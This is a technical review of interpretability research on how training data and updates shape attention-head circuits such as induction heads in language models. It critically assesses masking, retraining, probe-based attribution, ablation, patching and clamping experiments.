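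Masking the top samples made both kinds of head emerge later or more weakly, and inserting copies of those samples made them emerge sooner. Masking or inserting the same number of random samples had little effect. The main measure for induction heads was the attention a head gave to the correct earlier position in repeated random sequences. To check that this attention affected predictions, Chen and colleagues also removed the head from the 14M model and measured how much the score of the correct next token fell. The two measures ranked the interventions in the same order.

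They also ran a matched control with the same repeated two- and three-token sequences as the MDA samples and with similar entropy (a measure of how unpredictable the text is) and subject domain. The MDA samples still had the strongest effect, which is good evidence that the scores detect more than repeated phrases. However, the matched samples could still differ in reliability or in the distance between repeats, so some simpler property of the text could explain part of the difference.

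Changing the random seed of the scoring procedure produced largely the same top samples, so the ranking is stable. This does not show how much the effect of masking would vary between models with different starting parameters.

Retraining also can't confirm that the samples act through the target head's own parameters, the only ones MDA scores, because masking a sample removes its gradient from the whole network. Masking some of the samples may have delayed the induction head by delaying the previous-token head.

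In the 160M model, other heads compensated for some of the changes. One induction head's score fell by 0.26 while others' scores rose. In the 14M model, no head's score changed by much more than 0.1, and most changed in the same direction. Measuring only the target head could therefore exaggerate the effect on a larger model's overall ability to copy.

### The most influential samples

Many of the top samples for induction heads were repetitive and of little interest to a human reader. They included XML files with long encoded strings, program code, LaTeX, database rows and a string that repeated "Aczg" many times.

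The scores followed a power law, with a few samples scoring very highly and most scoring close to zero. The top 10 per cent of the positively scored samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. The other 90 per cent therefore accounted for at least half, which helps explain why masking the top samples did not stop the heads from forming.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the samples were specific to one head by comparing the three strongest induction heads in the 14M model with three other heads. The induction heads shared many of their top samples with each other and far fewer with the other three. The top 100,000 samples for one induction head were then scored for every head, and the scores were about ten times higher for induction heads than for most others. Masking or repeating these samples also changed the other induction heads. The scores therefore seem to identify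 data that promote induction in general rather than data that built one particular head.

The timing of the samples also makes it unlikely that the contents of particular batches set off the sudden emergence of induction heads, at least in these small models. Influential samples were spread evenly over the period that Chen and colleagues studied. They replaced the influential samples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from steps 1,000 to 1,100, 1,300 to 1,400 or 1,900 to 2,000. All three replacements worked better than random samples by more than three standard errors, so similar text from any of these stages could have the same effect.

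Chen and colleagues suggest that the model steadily accumulates evidence from the data until it has processed enough tokens, and that the head then forms quickly. But induction scores also rose in the run that masked a random 95 per cent of the samples, leaving only about 51 in each batch of 1,024. The number of updates may matter as well as the number of tokens, because Pythia models use Adam, which can take a step of nearly normal length even when most of the batch is masked.

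Chen and colleagues calculated MDA scores for OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and inspected the top samples, but did not retrain the models because of the cost. These samples included alphabetical word lists, tables of months and values, and repeated search phrases. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may respond to more abstract forms of repetition. A few examples are weak evidence for this, and without retraining, we can't tell whether the samples affected the heads at all.

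### Making new samples from the pattern

If the structure of the influential samples matters, artificial text with the same structure should also make the heads form faster. Chen and colleagues gave the 14M model's 2,000 most influential samples to the large language model DeepSeek-V3, which extracted about 900 patterns and wrote programs to generate new text from them. They added 100,000 artificial samples to the 14M model's training data, 20,000 to the 31M and 70M models' data, and 10,000 to the 160M model's.

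| Model | Source of the patterns | Induction score without insertion | With insertion | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 14M | 0.432 | 0.485 | +12.3% |
| 31M | 14M | 0.472 | 0.523 | +10.8% |
| 70M | 14M | 0.304 | 0.352 | +15.8% |
| 160M | 14M | 0.508 | 0.558 | +9.8% |
| 160M | 160M | 0.508 | 0.521 | +2.6% |

The scores rose modestly in every model, but the table does not show how much they would vary between runs. In the 160M model, patterns from the smallest model worked better than the 160M model's own. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the same structures promote induction heads at every size, so a small model can be used to choose data for a larger one.

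The table compares this artificial text with ordinary training, so it shows that the text helps but not that MDA was needed to design it. Anyone who knows what an induction head does could generate repeated random sequences, and training on those would show how much the patterns add.

Another experiment on the 14M model varied the number of samples and how they were inserted. Artificial samples worked better than natural ones up to 50,000 samples, but natural ones worked better at 100,000, perhaps because the artificial patterns became too repetitive. Natural samples also worked better when spread over 500 steps than when inserted all at once. The insertions had no clear effect on general language modelling or factual recall.

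### Are the samples necessary or sufficient?

Chen and colleagues conclude from the masking results that the samples are necessary for the head, and from the insertion results that they are sufficient. The masking results show only that the samples were necessary for reaching a certain score by a certain step. The heads still formed without them, and the masked, repeated and ordinary runs eventually reached similar scores.

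The word "sufficient" also needs qualifying. The extra copies were added to a run that would have formed the head anyway, so the experiment shows only that they were sufficient to speed up its formation. Showing that they could produce the head by themselves would require training a model on nothing else. Chen and colleagues describe the result better in their lay summary, where they say that they controlled the "emergence rate" of the circuits.

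The masking covered only the period of emergence, and later batches contained plenty of similar samples, so the similar final scores do not show that a head would form without any data of this kind. Testing that would require removing the training signal for copying throughout the run.

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models while ignoring the loss on the second token of any pair that had already occurred in the context. These tokens, 31.7 per cent of the training tokens, stayed in the text, but the model got no direct reward for predicting them by copying.

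At some point in ordinary training, 12 of the model's 128 attention heads gave more than 80 per cent of their attention to the correct earlier position, but only one did so in training with masking. At step 5,000, the ordinary model completed repeated random sequences correctly 93.7 per cent of the time, compared with 13.3 per cent for the masked model. A control with the same number of randomly chosen tokens masked scored 93.5 per cent. Training on fewer tokens therefore had almost no effect on copying, and the drop came from which tokens were masked.

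Together, these results suggest that strong induction heads depend heavily on a common type of training signal, but not on any small group of samples. The remaining head may have had other causes. When Şahin and colleagues copied the output of a layer with previous-token heads into an untrained model, some of its later heads matched repeated tokens slightly. Previous-token heads are also useful for other tasks, such as combining fragments of words, so some matching could develop without any reward for copying.

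### The link to in-context learning

Chen and colleagues also measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a passage with the average loss over the first 50. The induction heads weakened and this measure got worse when they masked influential samples, and both improved when they inserted copies of them. They call these results direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning.

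Chen and colleagues changed the training data, not the induction heads directly. Repetitive text could strengthen the heads and separately teach other parts of the network to use distant text. Induction-head strength and in-context learning would then rise and fall together even if the heads contributed nothing to in-context learning. They acknowledge that "latent confounders remain a possibility". Separating the two effects requires intervening on the heads, such as by ablating them or clamping them during training.

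Another problem is that copying can directly improve the measure of in-context learning. Şahin and colleagues used a similar measure, the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. It improved suddenly early in training in the ordinary model but got worse in the model with less reward for copying. When they counted only tokens that the model could not predict by copying, the sudden improvement disappeared and the two models did not differ significantly. Much of the measured link between induction heads and in-context learning may therefore exist because induction heads copy.

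The measure can improve when a model gets worse. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most other attention heads increased it. They suggest that the damaged model was worse at ordinary prediction, so earlier context could help with more tokens.

Şahin and colleagues also tested tasks where the answer does not appear in the question. For example, the model saw several countries paired with their capitals, then had to give the capital of a new country. Across 34 such tasks, average accuracy was 20.6 per cent for the ordinary model and 19.5 per cent for the masked one. Some of the examples happened to contain the right answer, which a model could copy. Without those examples, the ordinary model scored 15.1 per cent and the masked model 22.1 per cent.

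The exception was a group of three tasks involving whole sentences, where the ordinary model scored 39.2 per cent and the masked model 9.4. Most of this advantage seems to have come from copying, because when the examples excluded the right answer, the ordinary model fell to 4.7 per cent and the masked model rose to 18.1.

The main results come from one seed, although two further runs and a 2.8-billion-parameter model showed similar trends. They are good evidence that models can learn tasks from examples without many strong induction heads forming suddenly, but they do not rule out a contribution from the weaker induction heads that remained. The link that Chen and colleagues found is therefore best supported as a claim about using repeated text. The retraining experiments give little support to the broader claim that induction heads underlie most in-context learning.

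### When a linear probe beat gradients

Researchers can also use retraining to compare gradient methods with simpler ways of choosing data. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) does this for a harmful behaviour that appeared in OLMo 2 7B during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training stage in which the model learns to prefer an accepted answer over a rejected answer to the same prompt. The model almost always refused harmful requests before DPO, but afterwards it sometimes complied if the request ended with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. On 120 prompts of this kind, 7.63 per cent of its answers were harmful.

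Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 other prompts that triggered the behaviour. For each prompt, they subtracted the model's activations on a refusal from its activations on a harmful answer. They used the average of these differences as a linear probe, without training a classifier. They then calculated the difference in activations between the accepted and rejected answers in each of the 378,341 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the probe.

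They compared the probe with LESS, which compares gradients, and with another language model that judged how toxic each answer was. For each ranking, they removed the top pairs and repeated the preference training from the same starting checkpoint. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

| Ranking method | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 |
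| Gradients (LESS) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 |
| Linear probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 |
| Language-model judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 |

Removing 30,000 pairs chosen with the probe reduced the behaviour by 63 per cent, the best result in the table. In many of the top pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused it. Swapping the two answers in the top 30,000 pairs reduced the behaviour by 78 per cent, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 72.5 to about 68 per cent.

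These results come from Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the company's report on its own method, and the accompanying preprint. The probe did best in the main comparison, which removed 30,000 pairs. With 3,000 pairs removed, gradients and the judge did better than the probe. Removing 12,000 pairs chosen by gradients worked nearly as well as removing 30,000 chosen by the probe (3.10 ± 0.31 against 2.86 ± 0.23). The error ranges cover variation between prompts but not between training runs, and results for random removals ranged from 6.67 to 8.18 per cent. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients become noisy further down the ranking, but results for one behaviour in one family of models can't establish this as a general weakness.

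The probe's advantage in computing time is clearer. Ranking all the pairs took about 12 hours on an H100 processor with the probe and 128 hours with gradients. Neither figure includes the search for the 150 prompts that both methods used, which involved generating about 3.2 million answers.

The probe's success shows that someone cleaning a dataset may not need gradients. Kowal and colleagues also found that simple activation scores could filter fine-tuning data well. A ranking can therefore predict what retraining will do without describing the updates that produced the original model. The probe ranking uses no information from the preference training except the original model's harmful answers, so it could not show when the behaviour appeared or which parameters changed.

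To save computation, Xiao and Aranguri calculated the LESS gradients during a separate, smaller training run on a random 5 per cent of the pairs, then compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers. The probe therefore beat one approximate gradient method at choosing which data to remove. Gradients from the real updates might not have done worse than the probe, and choosing data to remove does not require identifying the component that changed.

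## Checking the component with checkpoints, ablation and clamping

Retraining can show that certain passages helped an induction head form, but not that they acted through that head's own parameters. To get evidence about the head itself, researchers can follow it across checkpoints, disable it in the finished model, or clamp its activations while the rest of the network trains.

### Following circuits through training

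Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion training tokens. In one of the four tasks, the model reads a sentence such as "When Ana and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" and should continue with "Ana". At each checkpoint, the researchers used gradients to score every connection between components, then searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance when they corrupted all the others.

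In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name into the prediction, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the model learned the task.

After that, the heads kept changing roles, while performance on the tasks stayed roughly constant. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, the model's main successor head (which predicts the next item in a sequence, such as Friday after Thursday) stopped doing this just as a head in another layer started.

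To find out whether the model was still solving the name task in the same way, Tigges and colleagues worked out the finished model's algorithm. Some heads detect the repeated name, others pass this information on, and the name movers use it to attend to the other name. The researchers tested each link by path patching, which alters one group of heads and lets the change reach the output only through a chosen later group. They divided the resulting effect by the effect of altering everything that feeds into the later group. After the circuit had formed, the ratios were generally above 50 per cent and did not change dramatically when heads swapped roles.

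The algorithm was therefore more stable than the heads that carried it out. An update at 4 billion tokens may have helped build the name mover in layer 4, but that head no longer acted as a name mover at 30 billion. Researchers who claim that an update built a component of a circuit should report the checkpoints at which the component was part of that circuit.

These were simple tasks in one family of models, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. Even in one of their four tasks, choosing "he" or "she", the set of components the models used sometimes changed significantly late in training.

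### Measuring how heads specialise

Tigges and colleagues had to know which behaviours to look for. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that doesn't require this, the local learning coefficient. It describes how quickly the range of acceptable parameter values shrinks as the allowed increase in loss gets smaller. If the loss rises as w² around the trained value of a single parameter, halving the allowed increase divides the range by √2, and the coefficient is 1/2. If it rises as w⁴, the range shrinks by a factor of only about 1.19, and the coefficient is 1/4. A lower coefficient means that the loss is flatter around the trained values and, roughly, that the component takes less information to specify.

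In practice, researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling parameter settings near the checkpoint and calculating

nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at the checkpoint)

where n is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly the loss limits the sampling. The refined version varies only one component's weights, and it can use the loss on a chosen kind of text.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues applied it to a two-layer transformer. Heads whose coefficients followed similar curves over training had similar functions. At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients on the ordinary training mix, but one had a much higher coefficient on computer code, suggesting that it had specialised in patterns common in code. The researchers also ablated each head and examined the tokens that became hardest to predict. For this head, those tokens more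 often involved punctuation and special characters.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues suggest that code may have significantly influenced the head. Their measurement shows that the loss on code is sensitive to the head's weights, but not that code trained them. Other text with similar punctuation could have produced the same head, and only a run with less code could test this. The estimate also assumes that the model is at a local minimum, which is unlikely in the middle of training, so they trust the order of the heads' coefficients more than the exact values.

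Both studies rely partly on timing, which is weak evidence about causes. So much changes early in training that many components will appear to develop together. A head may also emerge just as a skill appears because both depend on a third component. Even a head that emerges slightly before the skill may be an early sign of the change rather than its cause.

### Ablation and activation patching

Intervening on a finished model is better evidence that a component matters, but the result depends on the intervention. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with eight heads in each of its two layers on a task that requires induction. Ablating the strongest second-layer head lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, to about 98 per cent, and ablating any other single head in that layer made almost no difference. When they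 instead ablated all the second-layer heads but one, the strongest head alone also reached about 98 per cent. An experimenter who only removed heads one at a time could have concluded that none of them mattered much.

Ablation also needs a control, because removing any few heads from a layer may harm performance. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, compares ablating the chosen heads with ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers. In a 51-million-parameter model trained to retrieve a code word from earlier text, ablating four first-layer heads reduced accuracy from about 96 to 20 per cent, while ablating four random heads from that layer had no effect. This is good evidence that the small model relies on those four heads. Xu also reports small induction circuits in models with about a billion active parameters, but these models completed only 1 to 5 per cent of the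 artificial test sequences correctly before any ablation, so their ablation results are much weaker evidence.

Activation patching uses a pair of prompts to isolate one part of a computation. The clean prompt might be the sentence about Ana and Tom, and the corrupted prompt might be the same sentence with "Ana gave a drink to" at the end, so that the right answer becomes "Tom". A researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, replaces one activation with its value from the clean run, and measures how far the model's output shifts from "Tom" towards "Ana". Both prompts require the model to process English and predict a name, so patching parts that do only this should have little effect.

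In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda explains why the direction of the replacement matters. Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, while putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original was necessary. Each of two heads is sufficient but unnecessary if either can do the job alone, and necessary but insufficient if the job needs both. An induction circuit can contain both arrangements, because it needs both a previous-token head and an induction head but may have several of each.

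### The gradient approximation

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every activation tested. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

effect ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient

The gradient of the measured preference with respect to the activation is computed in the corrupted run. The calculation needs two forward passes and one backward pass, which take about as much compute as four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so testing each one at every position of a 100-token prompt by ordinary patching would take 120,000 forward passes. Nanda therefore estimates a speedup of about 30,000 times, although a researcher could also save time by patching larger groups first.

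The approximation assumes that the effect of changing an activation is proportional to the size of the change. This is often false for attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, and the correct one scores 4 lower than the other, so it gets 1.8 per cent of the attention. Patching raises its score to 4 above the other's, which increases its share to 98.2 per cent. The slope at the start is only about 0.018 per unit of score, so the linear estimate for this 8-unit change is an increase of 14 percentage points, but the real increase is 96.

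In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 Small, the approximation was good for the outputs of individual heads and most layers. It was poor for the residual stream (the running total of all earlier layers' outputs) and the first MLP layer, where patching makes a much larger change to the model's internal state. Nanda recommends using the method to find candidates, then checking them by other means. Tigges and colleagues used a more accurate version that averages gradients between the corrupted and clean values, much as LCA and ExPLAIND average them along a training step.

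Attribution patching looks very similar to the first-order formula for a training update, but the two measure different things:

| | Attribution patching | Attributing a training update |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient with respect to | Activations | Parameters |
| Multiplied by | The difference in activations between two prompts | The change in parameters over a step |
| Held fixed | The parameters | The probe set |
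| What it locates | A computation within one model | Learning between two versions of a model |

A previous-token head that formed long ago can have a large patching score on repeated text even if the latest update did not change its parameters. To relate patching scores to the update, a researcher could measure them before and after it, then test which parameter changes account for the difference.

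### Clamping activations during training

Ablation and patching show what a finished model uses, but not what delayed a circuit's formation. To find this out, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping, in which they overwrote selected activations throughout training so that part of the circuit worked perfectly from the start. The other parts still received gradients and had to learn as usual.

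A toy model with three parameters shows why clamping helps. Let the loss be ½(1 − abc)², with a, b and c all starting at 0.1. The gradient for a is multiplied by b and c, so its initial size is about 0.01. In ordinary training, a barely moves until b and c have grown, and all three seem to emerge suddenly together. The curve for a is therefore a poor measure of how hard a is to learn. With b and c clamped at 1, the initial gradient has a size of 0.9, and a approaches its final value smoothly.

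The real experiments used handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two labelled characters, followed by a third from one of the same two classes, which the network had to label. The labels changed randomly between sequences, so the network could not memorise them. In ordinary training, it first learned to guess between the two labels shown, which gave 50 per cent accuracy. Then its accuracy suddenly rose to nearly 100 per cent as induction heads formed.

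Singh and colleagues focused on the strongest induction head and clamped different parts of its circuit:

| Clamped part | Still to be learned | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | The whole circuit | Sudden drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| A previous-token head's attention | Everything else | Sudden drop with a similar shape |
| All of the first layer's part in the circuit | Matching the character and copying its label | Sharper drop over about 75,000 iterations |
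| Copying | The first layer's part and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer's part and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |
| The first layer's part and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |

They concluded that three subcircuits interact to produce the sudden change. One carries information forward from the previous token, one matches the current character to the earlier one, and one copies the label to the output. The role of copying was surprising because earlier work had often assumed that it was easy to learn.

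The subcircuit responsible for a delay depended on the data. Increasing the number of character classes delayed the whole circuit by making matching, but not copying, slower to learn. Increasing the number of labels delayed it by slowing copying, but not matching.

When Singh and colleagues gave each checkpoint from the ordinary run a perfect attention pattern and measured its loss, copying also appeared to emerge suddenly. Copying developed smoothly when they clamped the same pattern throughout training. In the ordinary run, copying had depended on the progress of the other subcircuits, which the checkpoints alone would not have shown.

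Clamping therefore gives stronger evidence about a component's role in learning than ablation after training. Ablation may show that a circuit needs both its previous-token head and its induction head, but not whether one formed late because the other hadn't formed yet. With clamping, researchers supply one of them early and measure how the rest of the learning changes. LCA's layer freezing also intervened during training, but it held layers at values from the same run rather than at the output of a perfect component.

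ExPLAIND's layer transplant is closer to clamping because it supplied trained weights. When Singh and colleagues gave new networks a trained first layer, the second layer learned much faster if both layers came from the same random starting point, because it had to learn where to find the information in the first layer's output. To reduce this dependence on the starting point, they clamped activations instead of weights.

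Clamping can change more than the researcher intends. Forcing every first-layer head to attend to the previous token greatly slowed learning, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying. Clamping the whole first-layer computation also made the task slightly easier by separating information that normally overlaps. The evidence comes from a very small network trained on an artificial task, so it doesn't establish that the same three subcircuits set the timing in a language model.

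MDA's retraining left open whether masking influential passages delayed the induction head by delaying the previous-token head. To help settle this, a researcher could clamp the previous-token head's output and repeat the masking. If the induction head still formed late, the passages must also affect it by another route.

### Heads that appear during post-training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for heads that emerge when a language model is trained further on reasoning. They identified circuits on mathematics problems and called a head emergent if it was in the later model's circuit but not in the original's. During supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, many such heads appeared, about half of them within 100 steps, and most remained until the end. Under GRPO, fewer heads appeared, and their number rose and fell with the reward.

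Some of these heads may have appeared for reasons other than training. Park, Jeong and Kang used the original model's answer style as the clean prompt for that model and the reasoning style for the later one, so the prompts changed along with the parameters. A head can also enter a circuit because its score moves slightly above the cut-off.

They tested the heads by ablating them in groups of about five to ten in two models trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and GPQA contains difficult science questions.

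| Model | Heads ablated | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | Emergent reasoning heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Heads only in the original model's circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B | Heads from a trivia circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | Emergent reasoning heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
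| 7B | Heads only in the original model's circuit | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
| 7B | Heads from a trivia circuit | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

The ablation results only weakly support Park, Jeong and Kang's claim to have strong causal evidence that the heads form a critical part of the new reasoning circuits. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the smaller model's fall from 30.0 to 26.6 per cent is a single problem. On two of the four tests, removing the original model's heads did more damage than removing the emergent ones. Removing the trivia heads ruined performance completely, which probably means the model needs them for almost everything. In the larger model, removing the emergent heads improved three of the four scores.

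Scaling the heads' activations also gave inconsistent results. Multiplying the activations of one group of GRPO heads by 1.3 in the original model raised its score on the MATH problems from 56 to 60, but halving them raised it to 63. The heads affect the model's answers, but these results don't show that strengthening them improves its mathematics. The experiments are better evidence that circuits identified by this method change during post-training than that the new heads carry the new skill.

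### Predicting a circuit from a trial update

In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) tried to predict which components a model would rely on after supervised fine-tuning. They trained the model for one pass through 1 per cent of the data, at 1 per cent of the normal learning rate, and then extrapolated from the resulting change.

Their method combines the two kinds of gradient. Let E(θ) be a component's attribution-patching score, which uses gradients over activations, and let S(θ) be the gradient of that score with respect to the parameters. If Δθ is the trial update, the first-order formula with E as the probe function gives

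E(θ + Δθ) ≈ E(θ) + S(θ) · Δθ

For the much longer path of full fine-tuning, they multiply the trial update by a number K and average the gradients at the two ends:

E(final) ≈ E(θ) + ½[S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

Nobody knows the right K in advance, so the method averages the scores over ten values of K. It also assumes that fine-tuning continues in roughly the direction of the trial update, an assumption that may fail if a circuit forms in stages.

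Chen, Zhu and Wang mainly tested the predictions by using them to decide how to fine-tune Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned one version by updating only the top-ranked 20 per cent of individual weights, and the other by giving larger LoRA corrections to higher-ranked weight matrices. The table shows accuracy on arithmetic.

| How the researchers chose what to train | Individual weights | Weight matrices |
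|---|---|---|
| No selection | 15.66 | 71.83 |
| Random | 43.77 | 76.41 |
| Scores from the original model | 55.83 | 83.52 |
| Scores after the trial update | 87.16 | 99.60 |
| Predicted final scores | 98.79 | 100.00 |

Random selection beat training without selection, so part of the gain comes just from limiting what the model can change. Scoring the model after the trial update produced most of the remaining improvement, and extrapolation added a smaller gain. Chen, Zhu and Wang found that extrapolation helped more on harder arithmetic. On logical reasoning, every way of choosing matrices scored at least 99.6 per cent, so that test could hardly distinguish them.

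These accuracies show that the predictions help choose which weights to fine-tune, but those weights need not match the circuit that ordinary fine-tuning would produce. A more direct test, on the task with two names, measured the overlap between the 50 components with the highest predicted scores and the top 50 in a fully fine-tuned model. The overlap was greater when the trial used 1 per cent of the data than when it used 10 per cent, but it fell when the trial used only one or two examples. Both rankings rely on the linear approximation of patching, so even a high overlap would not show that ablating the predicted components removes the learned skill.

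### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

A successful intervention on one circuit doesn't rule out another that can do the same task. In Singh and colleagues' network, the strongest induction head could solve nearly all of the task alone, and so could the other seven together. A search for the smallest circuit that keeps 80 per cent of performance would select only the strongest head. The other seven had also learned to do induction, so tracing only the strongest head's development would miss much of what the network learned in training.

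The connections between layers were also redundant. The network had three previous-token heads, and each could support above-chance accuracy in at least one of the strongest induction heads. Singh and colleagues also trained the network with only one second-layer head active, and any one of them was enough to learn the task, although more slowly than the full set. The head that emerged second in the full network was the sixth fastest of eight when trained alone, so the order of emergence partly depended on the other heads.

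Different heads can also learn the same task in different training runs. Xu trained the 51-million-parameter model with six random seeds, and all six learned to retrieve the code word using different heads. A result about a numbered head in one run is therefore weak evidence about the head with the same number in another run. The type of head or the algorithm seems more likely to recur.

Backup heads create a further problem because they may become active only when another head fails. Suppose a name mover adds 3 units to the model's preference for the correct name, and a backup head adds 2.5 if the name mover stops working. Ablating the name mover then lowers the preference by only 0.5, although the name mover supplied 3 units in normal use. Someone who used the ablation to check an update that built the name mover would greatly underestimate its contribution. Nanda describes backup heads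 in GPT-2 Small that adjust their attention after a researcher ablates a name mover.

Ablating the main head together with its likely backups can reveal the hidden effect, but this requires finding the backups first. It also measures only the group's combined effect, so it can't show how much each head contributed in normal use.

For these reasons, a claim that an update built "the" circuit for a behaviour is usually too strong. The evidence may show that the update strengthened one set of components that could perform the behaviour at a given checkpoint. To claim that the behaviour depended on that set, a researcher would also have to show that no other set could take over. To claim that the model could learn the behaviour only through that set, the researcher would have to block that set throughout training and find that no other circuit formed.
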